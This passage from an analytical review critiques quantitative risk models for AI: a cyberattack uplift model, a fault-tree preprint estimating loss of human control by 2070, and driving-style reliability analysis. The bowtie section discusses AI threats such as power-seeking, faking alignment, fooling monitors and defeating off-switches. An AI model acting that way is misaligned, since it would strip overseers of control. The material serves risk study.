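| Running code | 50% | 61% (10% to 92%) | 60% (23% to 90%) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% (18% to 95%) | 82% (26% to 95%) |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Disrupting systems | 80% | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost, $ million | 0.65 (0.3 to 1.5) | 0.70 (0.28 to 1.84) | 0.76 (0.38 to 1.53) |

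The published totals with AI can't be compared directly with the baseline without it, because the baseline figures multiply best guesses, whereas the figures with AI are the peaks of very lopsided distributions, whose averages are far higher. The most likely annual damage with the AI of 2025 is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline's $102 million, and the most likely chance of success is 1.6%, well below the baseline's 6.4%. Multiplying the best guesses in all three cases gives a success rate of 6.4% without AI, about 11% with the AI of 2025 and about 14% with the strongest AI. Annual damage rises to about 2.5 times the baseline with the AI of 2025 and 5.7 times with the strongest AI. This is only a rough check, because Murray and colleagues warn that best guesses from several experts do not combine properly.

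With 2025 AI, the total ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold spread. The highest value for the probability of success is 34 times the lowest. The same ratio is 16 for the number of crews, 8 for the number of attempts and 7 for recovery costs. If these four factors vary independently, the probability of success accounts for nearly half of the spread on a logarithmic scale. Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty.

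In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI increased the total risk, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The strongest AI raised it further. The most important factor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with gaining access, running code and disrupting systems.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead a skilled attacker, but part of the drop comes from how the mean is calculated. Suppose the baseline for one factor has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, which gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15, lowers the mean to 10. Three such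 factors multiplied together would cut the total risk by 59%, even though no most likely value changed. Murray and colleagues noticed this effect and advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

The ranges reflect only the experts' uncertainty about average values as well, so a rare attack with enormous damage could raise the true expected loss well above them. They also assume that defenders do not respond.

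### Testing the link to real attacks

The step from benchmark score to real success has no direct test, and some of the links look weak. No suitable benchmark covers negotiation, so the estimate of the chance that a victim pays is based on Cybench, on the grounds that its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption. The simulated experts' most likely value for that chance was 34% with the AI of 2025 and 30% with the strongest AI, the same as the baseline.

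The team ran several checks on the method. In one, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a reviewer was to assess, and the reviewer objected to all three. In another, the simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether they saw a model's result on Cybench or on BountyBench. In an earlier study, the simulated experts' answers were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the reviewer was attentive and that the simulated panel is consistent, but the panel's estimates could still be wrong.

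*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests how well simulated panels predict the known success rates of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws. The two leading models on the panels finished training before BountyBench and CyberGym came out, so they could not have memorised those results. This is a fair test of whether a language model can predict benchmark scores, but it does not test how those scores relate to break-ins at companies.

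In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before running uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. Researchers would use the risk model to predict the difference between the two groups. This would expose a wrong estimate, which agreement between panels cannot do. Smaller predicted effects would require larger studies. Detecting a rise from 60% to 66% in the chance of getting in would take roughly 940 independent attempts with AI and 940 without, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise to 77% would take about 120 of each. Such a study would test only one step under laboratory conditions, and nobody can run one on state espionage.

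They also suggest comparing the models with data from security companies. One of their models predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per crew once AI solves all of BountyBench, though the most likely figure in the simulated estimates rises by only 25%, from 200 to 250. The number of active ransomware groups grew by 40% between 2023 and 2024, so a 25% increase in attacks per crew would be hard to attribute to AI.

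### What the workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that covered this method and a rival proposal. The rival also uses a Bayesian network, but it includes defences and estimates whether a threat crosses a set threshold. The report is not an outside review, since four of its 11 authors work at SaferAI, but it describes the weaknesses frankly.

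The participants saw benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how often its use would succeed. Dependence between factors is another open problem, because most current models assume there is none. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten, so a more detailed model can be less reliable when data are scarce. Most models also treat the attacker and the defence as fixed, although both sides adapt in real attacks. The participants feared that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

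Any set of scenarios covers only part of the possible attacks, so the totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a defender compare two protective measures, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and checking whether they rank the measures in the same order, even if their dollar figures differ.

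Participants in the workshop disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Simulated experts cost little, and people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are rare. But a language model that estimates the danger of language models may share their blind spots, and a more capable one might deliberately skew its answers. The participants wanted human oversight and tests against known outcomes, but few such outcomes exist for catastrophic harms. They could not point to any comparable history for loss of control.

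With no outcomes to check a model against, they proposed testing parts of it, for example by comparing one step with an uplift study. They also recommended keeping a record of every assumption and its evidence, with a review whenever a much stronger language model appears or a new kind of attack is discovered. The ransomware example is already due for a review because much stronger language models have appeared, yet its BountyBench level is still based on five flaws that o3 found in 2025.

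## A fault tree for losing control of advanced AI

The workshop's participants could point to no comparable history for loss of control, but *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint from June, estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The estimate covers advanced AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet, rather than language models in particular. The paper belongs with the other studies because it uses a fault tree to calculate a probability and lists the inputs in an appendix, so a reader can recalculate the result.

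### The bowtie diagram

The paper includes a bowtie diagram, with the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers, the measures meant to stop a threat or limit the damage, are placed on the lines between them. The left half works as a fault tree, and the right half is an event tree, which traces the ways an event can turn out.

The top event is the loss of human control over an AI that pursues strategies of its own. Six threats lead to it, and each has two or three preventive barriers:

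| Threat | Probability by 2070 (range) | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% (10% to 20%) | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.62% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% (12% to 25%) | Tests and audits 50%, international rules 55%, computing limits 40% | 1.98% |
| AI only pretends to share human goals | 20% (15% to 30%) | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.70% |
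| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% (8% to 18%) | Oversight 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.49% |
| AI defeats its off-switch | 14% (10% to 20%) | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.18% |
| People misuse AI | 10% (5% to 15%) | Access controls 45%, international rules 55% | 2.48% |

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and corrigibility training teaches it to accept correction. The probability of the top event is

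sum over all threats of (threat probability × failure probability of each barrier).

For the AI that pretends, this gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%. The six paths add up to 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because the ranges for four of the threats extend further above the most likely value than below it. Using the average of each range instead gives a sum of 12.9%.

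Misuse has the lowest threat probability but the second-largest path total, because it has only two barriers. A third barrier that failed half the time would halve its contribution, so the result depends partly on how many barriers the analyst lists. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the preprint's main sources, Carlsmith warns of a similar effect in his own estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises and again got about 5%.

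The formula also applies each barrier's failure probability only once per threat for the whole period to 2070, although a barrier may have to hold many times. The probability that all three barriers against power-seeking fail is 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 11%. If ten power-seeking systems tested them independently, the probability that at least one would get through is 69%.

### Why the interval is so narrow

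The interval comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which samples the inputs at random, as in the cyberattack model. Each input had a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. In each of 1,000 rounds, the software drew every input separately and added up the six paths.

Drawing the inputs separately lets their errors cancel, because a high value for one threat is often offset by a low value for another. The standard deviation of each path is 20% to 24% of its average, but the standard deviation of the sum of all six is only 9% of its average. Recalculating from the appendix with every input independent gives a 90% interval of about 11.1% to 14.8%, slightly wider than the published one.

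The errors in these inputs are unlikely to be independent, because all six threats depend on whether advanced AI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build. If the six threat probabilities assume that figure, raising it to 90% multiplies each of them by 0.90 / 0.65 and increases the result from 12.8% to 17.7%, well outside the interval.

The paper's sensitivity test supports this. Setting all the threat probabilities to their lowest values gave 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gave 17.9%. Comparing this range with the published 90% interval is slightly unfair, because its endpoints are extremes. If the threat probabilities rise and fall together and the barriers stay independent, the 90% interval is about 9.4% to 16.6%, more than twice as wide as the published one. Setting every input to its lowest value gives 4.3%, and setting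 every input to its highest gives 30%.

Carlsmith saw the same problem in his own estimate, which ran from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for all his premises. He noted that sampling from distributions narrows this range but misses some correlations. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Individual experts' estimates vary far more than the preprint's results. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of "doom", which some people take to mean extinction and others the loss of control over society. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. The preprint acknowledges this difference and attributes its own narrow interval to the consistency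 of its model.

### Barriers on several paths

Four barriers appear on more than one path. Computing limits and alignment techniques each guard against three threats, and monitoring and international rules each guard against two. The simulation treats each appearance as a separate barrier with its own random draw, so in one round computing limits might fail 32% of the time against one threat and 48% against another.

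Using a single draw for each shared barrier doesn't change the average of the sum, because averages add whether or not the parts are related. But a high draw for computing limits now raises three paths at once, so the standard deviation rises from 1.14 to 1.36 percentage points and the 90% interval widens to about 10.7% to 15.2%.

Shared barriers also have the most influence on the result, which the sensitivity test partly missed because it left out computing limits and monitoring. Of the four groups of barriers tested, alignment techniques mattered most, changing the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. By the same method, computing limits change the result by about 11.5%, and monitoring changes it by about 7%, more than international rules or shutdown mechanisms.

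Dependence between barriers on the same path is more serious, because it changes the average. An AI that can fool its monitors may also have learned to fake its way through corrigibility training. If the training fails in 90% of the cases where monitoring fails, instead of 60%, the probability of the path for the AI that pretends rises from 2.7% to 4.1%. In the extreme case, the other barriers on each path always fail when the strongest one does, and the six paths add up to 38%. A shared cause can also make two valves fail together, but an AI trying to get past every barrier is a stronger reason to expect dependence. Carlsmith makes this contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

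The paper assumes that the barriers are independent. It also assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap, so that the paths can be added. But an AI that seeks power has good reason to defeat its off-switch and hide its goals. The numbers don't fit mutual exclusivity either. The most likely values of the six threat probabilities add up to 89%, which would leave only an 11% chance that none of the threats occurs. The highest values add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events, and the total would exceed 100% in about one simulated round in eleven.

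If the paths are independent instead of mutually exclusive, the chance that at least one succeeds is 11.8%, compared with 12.4% from adding their probabilities. The formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for independent threats. The larger problem is interpreting the threat probabilities when several describe the same AI.

### The severity score

The right half of the diagram has six consequences, each with a severity from 7 to 10 and its own barriers. The authors report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which they describe as conditional on the top event, humans losing control. They conclude that the barriers would keep average outcomes in the low-to-moderate range even then.

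Their methods section defines the score differently. It multiplies the probability of the top event by the failure probabilities of the barriers and by the severity, and adds the results:

| Consequence | Chance that its barriers fail | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
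| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 39.0% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Human disempowerment or extinction | 22.8% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |

The products add up to 14.1. Multiplying by the 12.8% probability of the top event gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85, so the published score already includes the chance that humans never lose control. The score conditional on losing control is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds consequences that may occur together.

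If the barriers are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the six consequences occurs once control is lost. The mildest has a severity of 7, so the reassuring conclusion doesn't follow.

The published interval for the score, 1.75 to 1.96, is also too narrow for the formula. It extends about 6% either side of its midpoint, compared with 12% for the probability of the top event. Multiplying an uncertain quantity by other independent uncertain quantities can't reduce the relative uncertainty. The simulation may have kept the top event's probability fixed while it varied the rest.

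The right half also matters for comparing the model with other estimates. The paper compares its 12.8% for loss of control with other writers' figures of about 10% and concludes that the results agree. But most of those figures are for extinction or an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects, and not for loss of control. The model's own figure for disempowerment or extinction is 0.128 × 0.228 = 2.9%, or about 6.8% with the lock-in of non-human values added, if the two are independent. Among the estimates the paper lists, the one for loss of control itself is a range of 10% to 80%, from a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI.

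### Estimates that already allow for safeguards

The formula needs the probability of each threat before any barrier acts, but the sources mostly estimate outcomes after people have tried to prevent them. Carlsmith's six premises show the difference:

1. Powerful AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible by 2070 (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
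4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the previous premises are true. Their product is about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. The probabilities for premises 3 and 4 already account for safeguards. He expects testing to reveal many problems before release, and he lowered the probability of premise 4 partly because people may respond to earlier, smaller accidents.

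Carlsmith's first four premises give a 13.5% chance of highly damaging power-seeking. The preprint gives a similar 18% for the same threat, then multiplies it by 11% for audits, international rules and computing limits. Multiplying Carlsmith's 13.5% by the same 11% would give 1.5%, but would count some of the same safeguards twice. His first two premises involve no safeguards and give 52%. Multiplying that by 11% would give at most 5.7%, nearly three times the preprint's 2.0% for this path.

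The preprint also draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. That estimate includes the efforts Ord expected people to make, and he wrote that it would have been substantially higher without them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord adds that the scenario he first had in mind doesn't directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents. He also expected people to build agents out of them, which they have since done.

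A third source is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The median chance they gave to AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although the first question already covered that outcome. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%. These are opinions about final outcomes, but the preprint bases its 18% threat of power-seeking on the 5% median without showing a calculation. It also cites the survey as evidence that AI systems subvert controls in 10% to 30% of tests, but the survey tested no AI systems.

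The barrier probabilities have even less support. For 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, the notes give no direct quotation for the value and mark it as inferred. Many of the notes cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, about whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist concludes that extinction "wouldn't be that easy", but this doesn't address how often a monitor misses a deceptive AI. For all 30 barriers, preventive and mitigative, the range extends exactly ten percentage points either side of the most likely value, so the ranges probably reflect a convention more than evidence about each barrier.

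### The case for using the model

The authors acknowledge that their inputs are subjective and highly uncertain, and that treating barriers as independent may underestimate correlated failures. They modelled only loss of control because they found too little data on other AI risks. They present the model as a transparent framework that others can refine, and use it to argue for more alignment research, international coordination and backup infrastructure. They also compare the result with the one-in-a-million risk that US and Canadian departments usually treat as negligible. Setting every input to its lowest value still gives 4.3%, which is 43,000 times that level. The conclusion that the risk exceeds this threshold therefore doesn't depend on the narrow interval, though it does depend on the expert judgments used as inputs.

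Other models of the same question give lower figures. In a post on the EA Forum, TD_Pilditch put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control by 2070 at 5.32%, plus or minus 3.42 points, assuming that AI with general human-level abilities exists by then. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% and argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty in the inputs spans several orders of magnitude. For example, if two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1% or 100%, their product averages about 25% but is 1% or less three times out of four. Triangular ranges that extend ten points either side of an estimate cannot represent uncertainty that wide.

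Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating such risks in coarse bands, for example orders of magnitude, rather than as precise probabilities. They also argue that fault trees of component failures can be insufficient for AI, because an AI can fail in ways the tree doesn't include. Extreme values of the preprint's inputs give results from 4.3% to 30%, which span two of these bands, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%.

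## Where the probabilities came from and which driving assumptions carried over

The estimate for losing control of AI is based entirely on opinion, because nobody can count such events. Other teams counted failures against an answer key, paid doctors to mark errors, used the language model's own confidence, or chose the numbers themselves. For example, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) took the numbers for the actuarial workflow in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* from calibrated token probabilities.

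| Study and system | Top event or failure | Source of the numbers | Oracle | Dependence | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, consultation notes | Unsupported or missing sentence | Doctors' annotations, then the authors' risk ratings | Two doctors per note, a senior one for disputes | Not modelled | None on patients |
| Bednarczyk and colleagues, discharge summaries | 14 failure modes | Reviewers' scores | Reviewers | Each failure scored separately | None on patients |
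| Moëll and Sand Aronsson, medical use of chatbots | Eight harms | Authors' scores | None | Not modelled | None |
| Syed and colleagues, agents in general | 12 failure modes | Authors' severity grades | None | Not modelled | None |
| *Recursive Governance*, simulated financial agents | One risk score per agent | Formula with chosen ratings | None | No term for it | None for the scores |
| Boston and colleagues, audit agent | Missed accounting error | Monitor findings with preset severities | 100 planted errors | Not modelled | Agent reported none of the 100 |
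| Cemri and colleagues, teams of agents | 14 failure modes | Labels on execution traces | A language model, compared with human labels | Not modelled | Benchmark results |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, hazard records | Wrong set of hazard codes | Counts from 267 test runs | Exact match with ECHA's record | Beta factor | Votes from the same runs |
| Custers and Aslansefat, actuarial work | Workflow fails | Calibrated token probabilities | Whether the run succeeds | Arrows between stages, AND gate | Ten runs per model |
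| *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, question answering | Wrong answer | Differences between sampled texts, model's own confidence | Benchmark answers | OR gate | 200 questions per benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues, household and driving agents | Unsafe state | Moves counted in execution traces | An expert's rule | Each state depends on the one before | Simulated runs |
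| Patel and colleagues, voting copies | Wrong majority | Formula with an assumed 5% error rate | None for the headline rate | Independent copies | None for the headline rate |
| Meyerson and colleagues, Towers of Hanoi | Wrong move | Errors on sampled moves | The puzzle's solution | Two runs compared for shared errors | A million moves |
| Ron, Nogueira, Almeida and their colleagues, generated programs | Wrong output | Test results | Expected outputs | Joint failures counted | The same tests |
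| Murray and colleagues, AI-assisted cyberattacks | Successful attack | Human and simulated experts, shown benchmark tasks | None for real attacks | Shared benchmark nodes, conditional steps | Ransom total against a published estimate |
| The bowtie preprint, advanced AI | Loss of control by 2070 | Authors' reading of expert opinion | None | Independent barriers | Other opinions only |

The studies of the audit agent, the hazard records, the question answering, the puzzle and the generated programs used an answer key to determine what counted as a failure. Their outputs are short or can be checked by a program. People or other language models judged some of the free-text outputs, and the rest were not judged.

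Custers and Aslansefat published a calculated probability of success for each of three small models, and also how often the runs succeeded:

| Model | Calculated probability of success | Successful runs out of 10 | Altered datasets on which the agents detected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 8 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 8 | 90% |

The tables label the first figure "uncertainty", but it behaves like a probability of success. An AND gate requires the modelling, review and explanation stages all to succeed. For Llama 2, the three stages score 0.910, 0.909 and 0.882, which multiply to 0.729, close to the published 0.735. If the figure is a probability of success, it makes sense that scores were lower for four of the six severe alterations of the insurance data, although they fell by at most three percentage points.

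Ten runs are too few to test the calculation, because nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The error detection results are more worrying. The model with the highest calculated probability also missed the most errors, and a model that detects no errors may well produce confident text.

### How a driving fault tree gets its numbers

Perception software in an automated car turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of the objects around the car. A fault tree might start with "the car hits a pedestrian" and work down to "the camera software misses the pedestrian". The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

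The failure rates are calculated from labelled data. People mark every pedestrian in recorded video, the software processes the same video, and an engineer counts the misses. The result applies to a limited domain, such as city streets in dry weather, and to one version of the software.

A miss in a single frame is rarely dangerous, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the car can no longer stop in time after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be

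0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

But a pedestrian missed once tends to stay missed, because the dark coat or the parked van is still there in the next frame. If nine misses in ten lead to another miss, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0039,

or about 0.4%. The software still misses 1% of frames on average. The independence assumption was wrong by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The engineer then has to turn runs of misses into hazardous events. With invented figures, the steps are:

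1. At ten frames a second, an hour with a pedestrian in view has 36,000 frames. Runs of misses last ten frames on average, so a new one starts on 0.1% of frames, and 39% of them reach ten frames. That makes about 14 dangerous gaps an hour.
2. If a pedestrian is in the car's path for 30 seconds of each hour, one dangerous gap occurs about every 8.6 hours of driving.
3. If a laser scanner independently misses a tenth of the same pedestrians, both sensors fail together once in 86 hours. If heavy rain makes it miss half of them, they fail together once in 17 hours.

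Engineers assess severity last, and it depends on the traffic situation. Under ISO 26262, they rate a hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or others could still avoid harm. Missing a pedestrian at 50 km/h gets a different rating from missing one at walking pace in a car park, although the software made the same mistake.

Engineers have traditionally used these trees without numbers. Noah Carlson proposed adding them in Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a set of conference slides. He considers a single failure probability good enough for hardware but too crude for software and learned components, and replaces it with a histogram of the time between violations. The histogram can distinguish two detectors that both average ten failures in ten hours, where one fails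 at even intervals and the other fails ten times in one minute.

In Carlson's method, a computer draws random values from the histograms and passes them up the tree to produce a distribution for the top event. Engineers compare its expected value with a limit that depends on the length of the mission and the acceptable risk. Intermediate events matter too, because a team can observe short braking distances long before it has seen enough crashes to estimate the crash rate.

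The histograms mix simulated and real driving, so Carlson checks how far the two differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For shares *p* in one dataset and *q* in the other, it is the sum of

p × log(p / q).

If a team planned for 10% night driving and the fleet does 30%, the divergence is 0.15 with natural logarithms. It would also be 0.15 if the share of roads with yellow instead of white markings rose from 10% to 30%, which might not matter. Carlson acknowledges that no particular value separates safe from unsafe. He also warns that the method depends on good fault trees, and that a tree may leave out conditions nobody thought of.

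### Where the language-model studies got their methods

Similar arithmetic doesn't prove that one field borrowed from the other. Tunctürk and colleagues say they took the failure expressions from HiP-HOPS (1999), the beta factor from IEC 61508 (the general standard for safety-related electronics), and the operational profile from software testing. None of these came from driving perception. ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, so some of the resemblance comes from both fields drawing on that standard.

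Other studies drew on other industries. Asgari and colleagues followed protocols for certifying medical devices. Jackson and colleagues describe fault trees as a nuclear industry method, although the first ones were developed for missiles. Wisakanto and colleagues drew on nuclear power and aerospace, where probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo programme. They mention a vehicle rule, UN R155, but it concerns cyberattacks on cars.

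Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University and the University of Warwick links this work more closely to driving. He worked on the statistics of autonomous vehicle tests and helped write HIP-LLM, the method behind the hazard study's failure ranges. His paper *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) compares five estimation problems: a coin toss, safety software in an industrial plant, an image classifier, an autonomous vehicle and a language model service. For each, it considers ten things: the claim, the unit tested, what counts as failure, the oracle, the failure process, dependence, the operational profile, variation within a demand, statistical uncertainty and how long the claim stays valid.

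Zhao argues that the old concepts of software reliability should stay but that the modelling becomes much harder. Only a coin toss is easy to model in every respect. Safety software must be tested on realistic demands, classifier labels can be wrong, and neighbouring miles of a test drive share roads, weather and traffic. Language model services combine most of these difficulties, and in a conversation each answer can also affect the next question.

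### An answer key for every demand

In driving, a label can be checked against a fact, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Tunctürk and colleagues make the same assumption in the hazard study and argue for it. They chose the task partly because an outside authority sets the right answer, and they leave tasks without one to later work.

The assumption does not hold for open-ended text. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, partly because the studies used different models, tasks and denominators. Only two of the 30 studies in an earlier review tested their system on data from another institution or population.

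Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that something failed. An awkward phrase should not count as much as wrong advice, and a team has to decide whether a refusal counts at all. If a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, refuses 60 and gets 40 wrong, its failure rate is 10% if refusals count and 4% if they don't. Zhao cites *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which found that newer models were right more often but also refused less and gave plausible wrong answers more often. People overlooked some of those errors, so a human oracle may miss more failures as models improve.

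A team can correct for a known error rate in its oracle:

true failure rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The formula recovers the true 3% from the 4.64% that the imperfect oracle measured in the opening example. If that oracle rejected 3% of good outputs instead of 2%, the same measurement would mean a true rate of 1.9%, more than a third lower. Zhao recommends having experts audit a sample of cases to estimate the oracle's error rates, since judges who agree with one another may share a bias.

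### A limited domain

A car company can make testing manageable by forbidding its software to drive in snow, but Zhao points out that the engineer also needs to know how often each route, kind of weather and traffic pattern occurs. Most of the language model studies with measured rates also limit their domain, for example to chemical records, GP consultations or a single puzzle, but they rarely show that their test inputs match real use.

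Classical risk assessment lists every possible harmful event, multiplies each event's frequency by its consequence, and adds the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can write the complete list and attackers adapt to defences. They recommend more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities, such as layered defences, early warning, and fault trees and FMECA without numbers. In an earlier project on hallucinations, 15% of the strategies in their catalogue looked highly promising and were new to the project, and another 31% had already come up or were in use.

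Their objection is convincing for a general chatbot but weaker for the hazard pipeline, because a team that tests the finished system doesn't need a list of causes. Any answer that differs from ECHA's record counts as a failure, whatever the reason. This is how the lost Gemini call showed up, although no node in the network represented it. Gutfraind and Bier also accept that frequencies become useful once enough data exist. Testing the whole system still provides no information about harms too rare to appear in the sample.

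How a team picks its tests matters as much as the domain. Zhao compares driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the hard manoeuvres, with a driving test that imitates normal traffic. Planted errors and simulated workplaces designed around one risk are like the lessons, because they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Tests that focus on hard cases can still give a failure rate for real use if the team knows how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose a company's software misses 4% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day, and half of its test frames show night scenes. The raw miss rate is 2.5%. If night driving makes up 10% of real use, the miss rate in service is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. A language model team can do the same with long and short documents if its usage log shows the share of each. Weighting cannot estimate the failure rate for a kind of input that the team never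 tested.

Driving engineers also have to test variations on one scene, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster. For language models, the counterpart is the same request worded differently. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B when they changed only the format of the prompt. The model is old, and the figure is an extreme. But if a request fails in one wording out of five, a test that uses only one wording will record it as always right or always wrong. A usage log that sorts requests only by topic would not show this variation.

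### From single errors to harmful events

Turning missed frames into hazardous events required several extra facts, such as how long the gaps last and where the pedestrian is. Two of the language model studies do something comparable. Wang and colleagues calculate how single moves lead to an unsafe state, and Murray and colleagues follow an attack from the first break-in to the financial damage. The clinical matrix covers nothing beyond the draft note.

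The unit of measurement also has to fit the harm. In Zhao's example, a customer support system answers questions about bills, and one demand is a whole dispute, which ends when the customer gets an answer, goes to a human, gives up or reaches a limit on the number of turns. A customer who gets four good replies and then a false statement that the dispute is settled has had a failed conversation, so the failure rate has to be measured per dispute, even though measuring it per reply would be easier.

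A failure table that lists kinds of failure without their rates doesn't show which ones happen often, and faults can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Adams studied nine large IBM software products and found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

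The severity assumption carries over in part. Asgari and colleagues tie severity to the consequences for the patient. Syed and colleagues give each failure one grade for a typical high-stakes setting, which is like rating a missed pedestrian without knowing the car's speed. FMEA's detectability score resembles ISO 26262's assessment of whether people can still avert the harm, but a doctor may have minutes to read a draft, while a driver has a second or two.

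Zhao includes severity in the claim. In his invented example, the company accepts the support system only if it can be 95% confident that severe failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support the claim. Twelve severe failures in about 670 conversations would produce these figures. If the rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

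### Separate sensors

A camera, a radar and a laser scanner measure different physical signals, so there is some reason to expect them to fail at different times. But fog or heavy rain can affect several at once. Edge Case Research's AND gate multiplies the failure probabilities and has no term for shared causes like these, so the independence assumption is just as open to doubt in driving.

Patel and colleagues assume independence twice. Their headline rate treats the copies as independent, and their formula for a whole workflow multiplies the reliability of every action, "assuming independent action failures". The bowtie preprint also treats its barriers as independent. Tunctürk and colleagues reject the independence assumption and add a beta factor.

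Models that read the same text can fail together, like two cameras behind one dirty windscreen. A check that draws on a different source of information is closer to a second kind of sensor, such as radar. For a medical note, a simple program could compare each drug dose with the prescription record. If the model gets a dose wrong in 1% of notes and the program misses 5% of those errors, 0.05% of notes reach the doctor with a wrong dose. That result still depends on whether the model and the program fail on the same drugs. A drug that the doctor has just prescribed may be missing from the record, and it may also be the one that the model is most likely to get wrong.

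### A frozen version

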